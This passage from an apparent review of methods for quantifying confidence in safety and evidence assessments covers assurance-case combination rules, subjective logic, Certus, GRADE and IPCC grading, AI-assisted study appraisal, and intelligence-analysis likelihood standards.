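One problem is that the combined confidence can depend on how finely the author divides the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an average. If a conclusion rests on one claim with 95% confidence and another with 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the author replaces the 95% claim with ten narrower claims that cover the same ground, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system or the evidence has changed.

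Graydon and Holloway found the same fault in a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory. They imagined a system with 21 hazards and poor evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them. The method gave the safety claim a support score of 0.765, slightly below the 0.801 it gave when that evidence was good. When they relabeled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079, which showed that listing those hazards separately had masked the poor evidence.

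Another counterexample is a Bayesian network that Zhao and colleagues designed for safety arguments, which includes a node for whether the list of hazards is complete. When confidence in the list drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, the network's probability that the system is safe falls only from 89.996% to 86.404%. Someone almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01%, but the published result fits only 0.1%.)

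The cause is one of the network's tables, which gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even when the hazard list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues described that figure as "very arbitrary". The software did the arithmetic correctly, but because of this table, the most important input could change the network's output very little.

Proponents had offered little evidence that their methods work. Cyra and Górski compared their method's answers with those of 31 master's students, who judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, roughly as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument again. But Cyra and Górski apparently used the same answers to tune the method and to test it. Thirteen of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would make assessments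 more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a few strange results at extreme inputs don't prove a method useless in ordinary cases, but they put the burden of proof on its proponents. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether harmless differences in how people write the argument leave the result largely unchanged, and whether systems given low confidence scores have more accidents. Without such evidence, they see no good reason to let a confidence score decide whether a critical system goes into service.

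### Choose the rule by how the subclaims relate

Bloomfield and Rushby's report of December 2025 is partly a reply to this review. They think most of the counterexamples arise because the methods use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that each claim follows from its subclaims and sideclaim, and that they are willing to accept all of these as true. Then they look for defeaters and deal with them. They measure the argument's strength numerically only if it passes both stages.

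They have also changed how they calculate confidence. They used to recommend the product rule or the lower Fréchet bound for every step. Both produced very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, and neither took much account of the argument's structure. Now they start from the reason the argument has several subclaims. They consider all the ways the parent claim could be false and ask how many of those each subclaim rules out.

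**Multiplied doubts.** Sometimes the subclaims are separate grounds for the same conclusion. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%. If they are independent, multiplying them gives a combined doubt of 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

A **weighted average** applies when each subclaim covers a different case. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including the two hazards together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by risk is 90.5%.

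The **maximum** applies when one ground rules out every problem that another does. The weaker ground then adds nothing, so the confidence is that of the stronger one. The maintenance memo and the contractor's letter that copied the same sensor reading are an example. The maximum is also a cautious choice for separate grounds when nobody can show that they are independent.

If each subclaim builds on the ones before it and the conclusion needs all of them, Bloomfield and Rushby use the chain rule for conditional probability. For more complicated dependence, they recommend a Bayesian network designed for that step.

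Whatever the rule, they then multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. The table applies all seven of their formulas to the three confidences from the bridge report, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate to the conclusion | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It needs all three, and their dependence is unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
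| It needs all three, and each builds on the last | Conditional chain, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the later claims | 0.761 |
| Each covers a different case, with equal risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each covers a different case, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| They are separate grounds that overlap completely | Maximum | 0.9 |
| They are separate grounds with independent doubts | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

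The doubt left in the conclusion ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. An assessor who wants a particular answer could get it by describing the relationship differently, without changing any of the confidences.

### Whether the reply meets the counterexamples

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, an incomplete hazard list does lower confidence in the top claim. The list's completeness is a sideclaim, so the calculation multiplies by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, confidence in the top claim is 89.9% if confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. At 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, though the logic check would already have rejected the argument.

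That last figure, 0.09%, is too low if it is meant as the probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even when the list of its hazards is bad. It is better read as confidence that this particular argument establishes safety.

The same multiplication gives too low a figure in the software example. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in the sideclaim that testing and automated analysis are independent enough. Multiplying the 99.5% by this gives just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But if the two methods turn out to share a weakness, we can still count the 95% from testing, so the overall confidence is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

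Their answer to the splitting problem is less convincing. They call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and because confidence in each small part would be lower than in the whole. But to keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall from 95% to about 75%, and the rule doesn't ensure that. The weighted average is a better defense. If the original claim carried half the risk, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the result stays at 72.5% however many parts there are. This works only if someone estimates each claim's share of the risk instead of counting claims.

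Bloomfield and Rushby agree that a single weak claim among many hardly changes the result their rules give. They rely on the logic check to catch it, since no assessor would accept a claim with very low confidence as true. But they set no threshold, and their own examples include subclaims at 80%. If nineteen claims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, the average is about 98%, but a conclusion that needs all twenty cannot have a probability higher than 80%.

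Both figures can be correct, but they are probabilities of different things. The average is the probability that the system will cope if exactly one of twenty equally likely situations arises, not the probability that it could cope with all twenty. "The system is safe" could mean either, and the assessor has to notice which meaning the argument depends on.

Multiplying doubts has a similar weakness. In the sensor example from the previous section, the crack had a 30% chance of growing before anyone looked at a reading. Two reports that contain no information would each leave it at 30%. But multiplying the doubts gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so growth now appears more likely than not. The rule counts the starting probability twice, as if each report had supplied it separately. The calculation doesn't detect this error, but Bloomfield and Rushby would catch it earlier because they first check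 the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

The reply answers some of the counterexamples with better arithmetic and leaves the rest to people, who have to reject the weak claims, notice the worthless evidence and identify the pattern correctly. That is reasonable when the people are good at these tasks, but the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for would now have to cover the logic check as well. When an AI drafts the case, it also chooses the pattern that the assessors have to question.

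The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Graydon and Holloway object mainly to using a calculated number to decide whether to put a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby judge a case mainly by its logic and defeaters. They recommend the numbers for comparing arguments, finding weak spots and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An inspector might assign 0.6 to "the crack is growing" and 0.1 to "it is not growing", and leave the other 0.3 uncommitted. The belief in growth is then 0.6, and the plausibility of growth, which is one minus the belief in the opposite, is 0.9.

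Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses three scores that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor can calculate them from a record of r results in favor of a claim and s against it:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If 89 tests succeed and nine fail, the scores are 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. To get a single probability, the assessor adds a share of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. Both records then give 0.9. The three scores show that more testing could easily change the first result, while the failure rate in the second is already fairly well known. This would help the bridge owner distinguish a claim that needs more evidence from one that needs a repair.

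Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole assurance case in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Every claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets the three scores. Separate operations combine claims that must all hold, combine alternatives, and merge several sources of evidence for the same claim. Each inference also has scores for how far the conclusion would follow if the premise were true and if it were false. The method is compositional, meaning the software works out the scores for each part of the argument from the parts directly below it.

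In their example, every inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. With perfect evidence at the bottom of the argument, the top claim has a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. With no evidence, it is completely uncertain. The inputs are invented, so the example shows how the calculation works but doesn't test whether it is trustworthy.

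Even with three scores, evidence from shared sources can be counted twice. If two documents report the same eight successful tests, merging them as independent sources reduces the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.11, as if there were sixteen tests. Herd and colleagues include an averaging operation for dependent evidence, which would leave the uncertainty at 0.2, but someone has to know that the documents overlap. They say that real cases often violate the independence assumption, for instance when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model, and they leave handling this properly to future work.

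Bloomfield and Rushby consider this family of methods a poor fit for assurance cases. They think the scores may help in judging evidence, but not in the reasoning built on it, where their own method has already addressed disbelief by dealing with defeaters. Researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining Dempster–Shafer scores and haven't agreed on one. The extra scores can still hide a gap in the evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested one such method on a system with strong evidence for three of its four safety requirements and very little for the fourth. The method assigned 97% of the belief to "very high confidence" that the software was safe.

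### Safety cases for AI systems

Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for an advanced AI system. The top claim was that deploying the system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They worked through one small part of the argument in detail, the claim that the developer could take the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Bloomfield and Rushby's three-step example of detection, updating and shutdown comes from this part of the argument.

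The fragment has seven components. Each of the three steps has two, a probability based on its evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. The seventh is a sideclaim that the steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave the components invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower Fréchet bound is 0. The product rule gives 0.17.

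Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 21.8% covers only the three steps, not the seventh component. For those steps alone, the lower bound is still 0. A manager could therefore hear "no confidence at all" or "about one in five" based on the same judgments. The bound of 0 means only that the separate numbers guarantee no minimum level of confidence, not that the plan will fail.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backward from a target of 95% confidence in the fragment, which would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. The two rules nearly agree here because every doubt is small. In a full safety case with 100 components that all have to hold, each would need about 99.95%. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in how staff will behave during an attack nobody has seen before.

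This result assumes that every component of the argument is essential. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of support could help. Two lines with independent doubts would need only about 91.5% confidence each to give a component 99.3%. But independence would be hard to show in this case. They note that the monitoring, the updating and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget, people and research, so one shortage could weaken all three.

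Adding claims can also make a careful argument look worse. If one author states a condition that another leaves unsaid, the product of the confidence values falls, even though the more explicit argument is easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method let assessors adjust the result upward to allow for this. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

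They found the numbers more useful for deciding what to investigate. One defeater was that earlier attacks had gone undetected for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure had ignored the shutdown procedure. On their invented figures, refuting the first would raise confidence in the fragment from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. The first also seemed more likely to be true and easier to investigate, so they would start there. This ranking can be useful even if 0.17 is far from the truth, as long as the errors don't affect the two defeaters very differently.

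Barrett and colleagues also propose having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities, but even with better estimates, seven of the probabilities would still have to be above 99%. They call it an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence required for the most serious harms.

### What practitioners use

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often mentioned assessing confidence through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred methods without numbers. They complained that confidence assessment takes extra work and comes with too little guidance, and that the results are subjective and hard to interpret or trust.

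Barrett and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 as having a negative view of numerical methods, five as having no clear opinion and one as positive. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. No more than two people named Assurance 2.0 as a method they used to gain confidence, and the same was true of Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory. The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, few of these engineers use the methods that researchers publish.

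Two of the interviewers, Diemert and Weber (2025), have tried to design something that practitioners would accept. *Certus* presents their small programming language for confidence in assurance cases. An engineer describes each piece of evidence in words such as "low", "high" or "very high". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range of values with soft edges. "High", for instance, fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. The engineer therefore doesn't have to justify choosing 0.93 over 0.92.

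The engineer then writes a rule for each step of the argument. For example, a rule might set the conclusion to "low" if either piece of evidence is "low", and to "high" otherwise. Defeaters also have confidence levels, and they lower confidence in the claims they attack. Anyone can read the rules, which addresses the complaint that other methods work like black boxes.

Writing a rule for every step could take a long time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a Dempster–Shafer method. That size is close to the average of six published cases. The hours are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that software supplies a sensible default for four steps out of five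 and that an engineer needs five minutes for each judgment about a piece of evidence. Those judgments account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If engineers had to write out every possible combination, Certus would require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

Default rules for combining confidence can reintroduce the earlier errors. Certus has a ready-made rule that converts the words to scores from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages them and rounds down. One "very high" claim and one "zero" claim average to "low". Splitting the "very high" claim into ten "very high" claims raises the result to "high", the same error that raised 72.5% to 90.9%. But Certus displays the rule with the argument, so a reviewer can see that it is an average and replace it with the minimum, which gives "zero" in both cases.

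## Evidence grading: ordered categories and published rules

With Certus, each engineer writes the rules for one argument. Evidence grading also uses words instead of numbers, but a committee writes the rules once and publishes them for everyone to apply. The best-known scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which health researchers began developing in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organizations in over 20 countries endorse or use it.

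Supporters of grading think that a probability such as 0.85 claims more precision than anyone has. Nobody can explain why a set of drug trials deserves 0.85 and not 0.8, and a reader who disagrees has only the number to argue with. A grade of "moderate" comes with a written reason, for instance that five of the ten trials did not blind their patients, and the reader can check it. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, don't promise that reasonable people will reach the same grade. They see the merit of the method in making each judgment explicit. (A newer GRADE Book is gradually replacing the handbook.)

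A grade is still a degree of confidence in a claim. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty of evidence as how sure one can be that the true effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or inside a chosen range. An example is how sure one can be that a drug prevents at least one stroke per hundred patients. GRADE has four levels of certainty. "High" means that the true effect is unlikely to differ substantially from what the research found. "Moderate" means that the likelihood of a substantial difference is moderate, and "low" means that it is high. "Very low" means that the research gives no reliable indication of the true effect. GRADE does not assign probabilities to these levels.

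### From starting level to final grade

Reviewers grade each outcome separately. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of compression stockings on long flights. Their text is a chapter of the handbook for authors at Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. The same stockings get three different grades:

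| Outcome | Evidence | Reason for lowering | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms | 9 studies, 2,637 people, risk 90% lower | None | High |
| Clots in surface veins | 8 studies, 1,804 people, risk 55% lower | The data also allow a small increase in risk | Moderate |
| Swelling | 6 studies, 1,246 people, 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale | Unvalidated and unblinded measurement | Low |

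Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", while evidence from other studies starts at "low" because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. With ROBINS-I, a newer tool for judging bias, all studies can start at "high", but reviewers then normally lower non-randomized studies by two levels. *Core GRADE*, a simplified version of GRADE published in the BMJ in 2025, keeps the original starting levels (*Core GRADE 4*, 2025).

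Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the grade:

- Risk of bias. In the only study behind one comparison of back surgery with other treatment, the surgeon rated the results, knowing who had had the operation.
- Inconsistency. The studies find very different effects and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness. The studies answer a slightly different question. One panel took two levels off good trials of antiviral drugs for seasonal flu when it used them as evidence about bird flu.
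- Imprecision. There are too few patients or events. A single trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease, with 11 patients, loses two levels.
- Publication bias. Of 74 antidepressant trials that the US drug regulator examined, journals published 37 of the 38 it considered positive and only 14 of the 36 it considered negative.

A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two, except that suspected publication bias never costs more than one.

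Three things can also raise the grade, almost always for studies without randomization. The first is a large effect. If a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, the grade may rise by one level, and a fivefold change may raise it by two. Observational studies of bicycle helmets found such a large reduction in head injuries that Schünemann and colleagues suggest a grade of "moderate". The second is an effect that grows with the dose. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart and circulatory problems by about a third at low doses and more than doubled it at higher ones. The third is an effect that appears even though the likely biases would have hidden it. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, although the nonprofit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

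Within one outcome, GRADE roughly adds up the problems, so two serious ones lower evidence from "high" to "low". In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann and colleagues warn against doing this mechanically, because certainty is a continuum. They suggest lowering the grade for at least one problem when two are borderline.

### Several critical outcomes

A panel that recommends for or against a treatment needs a single grade for all the evidence behind its decision. It first decides which outcomes are critical, then takes the lowest grade among them as the overall grade.

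The same evidence can receive different overall grades depending on which outcomes the panel considers critical. High-quality evidence shows that giving preventive antibiotics to patients on ventilators reduces infections and probably deaths, but the evidence on whether it increases antibiotic resistance is poor. The overall grade is "low" if the panel considers resistance critical and "high" if it considers resistance important but not critical.

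A panel can also change its mind about which outcomes are critical after seeing the results. In the handbook's example, a panel considers statins for people at high risk of heart disease. The evidence on heart attacks, strokes and side effects is of high quality, but the evidence on coronary deaths is only moderate, so using the lowest grade would make the overall grade "moderate". Most people, though, would take a statin to avoid heart attacks and strokes even if it didn't reduce deaths, as long as it didn't increase them. The panel therefore no longer needs the estimate for deaths to make its decision, and the handbook recommends an overall grade of "high".

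This is a sensible way to ask which claims the conclusion needs. It also lets a panel that dislikes a low grade remove it by reclassifying an outcome, though the panel has to do so openly.

### Linked evidence

Sometimes no trial has compared drug A with drug B, but some trials have compared each of them with a placebo. A network meta-analysis combines such trials to estimate the difference between A and B indirectly. In 2014, Puhan and colleagues set out the Working Group's method for grading these estimates. The indirect estimate starts at the lower of the two placebo comparisons' grades, so if A against placebo is "moderate" and B against placebo is "low", A against B starts at "low". Reviewers lower it further if the two sets of trials differ in ways that could distort the comparison, such as sicker patients in one set.

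If some trials have also compared A with B directly, reviewers give the combined estimate the higher of the direct and indirect grades, then lower that grade if the two estimates disagree or the combined result is imprecise. GRADE therefore uses the minimum for links in a chain and the maximum for separate routes to the same answer. The maximum is the cautious choice for separate support, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme.

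Recommending a medical test depends on a longer chain of claims. A test helps patients only if it classifies them correctly, doctors act on the result, and the treatment works on the cases that the test finds. In the handbook's example, the last link is doubtful. CT scans miss fewer kidney stones than an older X-ray method, but the extra stones are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment, so finding them may not benefit anyone. For this reason, well-run accuracy studies start as high-quality evidence about accuracy but usually provide only low-quality evidence for recommending the test.

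*The GRADE approach for tests and strategies*, the Working Group's guidance on such chains, allows panels to use the certainty of the weakest critical step as the overall certainty. Whether a step is critical depends partly on how often an outcome occurs and how much it matters. Where no study has measured the effect of testing on patients' health, panels have to model it, formally or informally, as Schünemann, Mustafa and Brozek explain in *GRADE evidence to decision frameworks for tests in clinical practice*. A typical model multiplies rates along the chain to estimate how many patients benefit, but the certainty grade doesn't shrink through multiplication.

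When possible, it is better to measure the final outcome directly than to infer it from a chain of claims. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients with breathing trouble to have a blood test for heart failure or not. The tested group left the hospital sooner and at lower cost, with no increase in deaths or illness. Because the trial measured how testing affected patients, no one has to combine separate grades for the test's accuracy, doctors' decisions and treatment.

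### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a different system, which Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in guidance for report authors in 2010. Report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence allows, they can also state a probability using terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%.

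Unlike GRADE, the IPCC scale has no starting level and no list of deductions. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but two teams may assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. This flexibility suits a field where the evidence includes physical theory, ice cores and computer models, and where randomized trials on the whole planet are impossible, but it also gives outsiders less to check.

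Agreement among studies is informative only if they could have disagreed. Ten papers that use the same temperature record share a source, so their agreement doesn't show that the record is right. The guidance accounts for this by describing evidence as most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

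The guidance suggests rating a finding separately from any finding it depends on. An author might have high confidence that a given amount of warming would melt an ice sheet, but low confidence that the warming will occur. Keeping the ratings separate avoids a bad combination rule but leaves the reader to calculate the combined confidence.

### Testing the lowest-grade rule

The *GRADE Handbook* justifies the lowest-grade rule by saying that overall confidence can't be higher than the lowest confidence for any critical outcome, so the lowest determines the overall grade. For claims that must all hold, the lowest confidence is an upper limit on overall confidence (the upper Fréchet bound). But it doesn't follow that overall confidence equals that limit, because it can be lower.

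GRADE's levels have no numbers, so testing the rule means borrowing some. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent claims:

| Confidence in the ten claims | Lowest-grade rule | Probability that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8, nine certain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One at 0.8, nine at 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |

The rule gives the same answer in all three cases, although the conclusion is probably unsupported in the last one. For claims that must all hold, it is the least cautious rule available, even though people often call it cautious because it picks the worst grade.

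Grading a chain by its weakest step also fits badly with how GRADE treats a single outcome, because the grade then depends on whether the flaws are in one body of evidence or two. Suppose the accuracy studies of a screening test have one serious flaw and the trials of the treatment have another. Each body of evidence is "moderate", so the whole chain is "moderate". If one trial of screening and treatment together had both flaws, reviewers would take off two levels and rate the evidence "low".

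The main reply is that GRADE rates a body of evidence for one effect and was not designed for long chains of claims. A Cochrane summary table has at most seven outcomes, and usually only some of them are critical. Three independent claims at 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.51, so using 0.8 for all three together still overstates confidence considerably, but by much less than it would with ten claims.

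Critical outcomes are also seldom independent. The same trials often measure several of them, so a fault in how the trials assigned patients would affect them all. When the estimates are wrong together, the lowest grade is close to the right overall grade. A panel also doesn't always need every estimate to be correct, as the statin example shows.

This defends the rule fairly well for the guidelines it was made for, but not for a twenty-claim report, where "moderate" on every claim would become "moderate" for the conclusion. The handbook's warning against mechanical grading would support lowering the grade further for a long chain. But GRADE has no published criterion for how much to lower it, so two users could no longer be expected to reach the same result.

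### Whether people agree, and whether the grades predict anything

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that grades are repeatable. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people, including students and members of the Working Group, to judge the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. The reliability of their ratings rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The raters had done two training exercises beforehand. The experiment compared GRADE with unaided impressions, not with probabilities, so it shows that published criteria help but does not show that words are more repeatable than numbers.

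Raters can also agree on a grade that is wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested a version of GRADE that US review centers use. They prepared 160 sets of evidence of varying quality on questions for which the evidence had eventually become strong. Reviewers graded each set without knowing the final answer. Estimates with high grades matched that answer less often than users of GRADE expected, and estimates with low grades matched it more often than expected. The grades were barely better than chance at distinguishing an estimate that held up from one that didn't, ranking such pairs correctly only 56% to 58% of the time.

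The test may be unfair to low grades, because the questions that end up with strong evidence could be those that even early studies got roughly right. Still, the test is a reason to check how often findings graded "high" survive before reading that grade as a probability.

### Automating the grades

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites estimates that judging the quality of a study takes 30 to 60 minutes. In *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment*, a review in BMC Medical Research Methodology, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies of 12 tools meant to speed up this work. Nine of the studies concerned RobotReviewer, which judges the risk of bias in randomized trials, with a reported accuracy of 71% to 78%. Half of the tools needed human supervision. The review came out in June 2026, but its search ended in February 2025,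 so it misses the most recent work.

URSE, a system that appeared two months after that search, applies an adapted version of GRADE to randomized trials. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared URSE's grades with those of human reviewers for 115 Cochrane reviews. The grades agreed 63.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

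URSE judged the individual criteria much more accurately than the final grade. Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, 90% for inconsistency, 98% for the quality of the review's methods and 73% for risk of bias. The product of these figures is 62%, very close to the observed agreement on the final grade. That is what one would expect if errors in separate criteria accumulate, though the match may be partly luck, since a mistake on one criterion doesn't always change the grade.

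Decision rules do far better when people supply the difficult judgments. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, tested such rules on 374 direct comparisons from two network meta-analyses. The inputs included people's ratings of each study's risk of bias and indirectness. The program's grades matched the reviewers' consensus for all 292 comparisons with only one study. For the other 82, the overall grade matched 96% of the time. The reviewers saw the suggested grade before confirming or changing it, which probably increased agreement. The test covered three of the five reasons for lowering a grade and left out indirect comparisons, where the rules for linked evidence apply.

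Language models could supply the judgments too. Woelfle and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, compared five models with human consensus on three checklists related to GRADE. The models were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers also paired a human with a model and left an item undecided when the two disagreed:

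| Checklist | One human | One model | Human and model, decided items | Items left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA (how well a review reports its work) | 89% | 63–70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR (how sound a review's methods are) | 89% | 53–74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 (how close a trial is to everyday practice) | 75% | 38–55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

A single model was clearly worse than a single person. Pairing a model with a person worked well for the first two checklists, because a second person would have to look at only about a third of the items. For PRECIS-2, the second person would have to look at almost three quarters of them.

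Newer models still had trouble with some judgments. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,423 articles, using a checklist for research on medical teaching. Agreement with human raters, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the model and the part of the checklist. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and evidence that the measurements were valid. The models scored validity much higher than people did, so an author who relied on them would tend to overrate studies with poor measurements.

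*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) found that the model agreed with people about how trials had randomized their patients roughly as well as people agreed with each other. On overall ratings of bias, its agreement with people fell clearly short of the roughly 80% that the best pairs of human reviewers reach. Stronger models have appeared since all these tests, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now.

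The GRADE Working Group is building a tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of decision rules for each part of a grade, for both ordinary and network meta-analyses. GRADE experts have checked the rules, and a first version is online. The developers are still evaluating it and have yet to seek the Working Group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later. The design requires human oversight, and the grade comes from published rules rather than a model's own confidence estimate.

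A person must still supply or check some inputs to those rules. Gordon Guyatt, one of the handbook's editors, is working on an AI tool for a simpler version of GRADE, and his *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) lists these inputs, including the original question, the source of the baseline risks, the statistical model and the smallest effect that matters to patients. These choices can change a grade even when the evidence stays the same. In trials of two treatments for narrowed neck arteries, 1.1% of patients died after one and 1.3% after the other, and the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 percentage points in one direction to 1 in the other. Under the handbook's rules, reviewers would not lower the grade for imprecision if only a difference of more than one point matters, but they would if smaller differences matter.

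## Intelligence analysis: separate likelihood from confidence and expose assumptions

GRADE gives each outcome one rating, for how far to trust the estimate. Intelligence analysts state how likely something is and, separately, how good the basis for that judgment is. They are also supposed to name any assumption that would overturn the judgment if it proved false.

Suppose two advisers each tell the bridge owner that the crack is "likely" to be growing. One has ten years of measurements, and the other has a single sensor reading. If the owner has to act today, the same action makes sense in both cases. If the decision can wait a week, another measurement is probably worth paying for when there is only the single reading, but not when there are ten years of measurements. If the owner also knows that the second adviser's judgment assumes the sensor works properly, the owner can test the sensor.

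In the earlier sensor example, the probability of growth after one "growing" reading was 72%, which already allowed for a faulty sensor. Testing the sensor would raise that probability to 79% if the sensor is sound, or lower it to 30% if it is faulty. The likelihood is 72%, and a statement of confidence should show the owner how far that figure could move. The owner shouldn't lower the 72% because confidence is low, since that would count the same doubt twice.

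### What the US standard requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, sets rules for their written analysis. Analysts who express a probability in words have to choose from fixed terms. Britain has a similar scale, described in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts.)

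| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
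| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The probability range for each word is meant to keep writers and readers from giving it different meanings.

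Confidence is separate from likelihood. In the US standard, confidence can reflect the logic and evidence behind a judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Under that standard, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

ODNI also tells analysts to describe anything that affects the quality of their sources, such as a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception. They should distinguish information from assumptions and from judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also consider other explanations and list signs that would change their minds.

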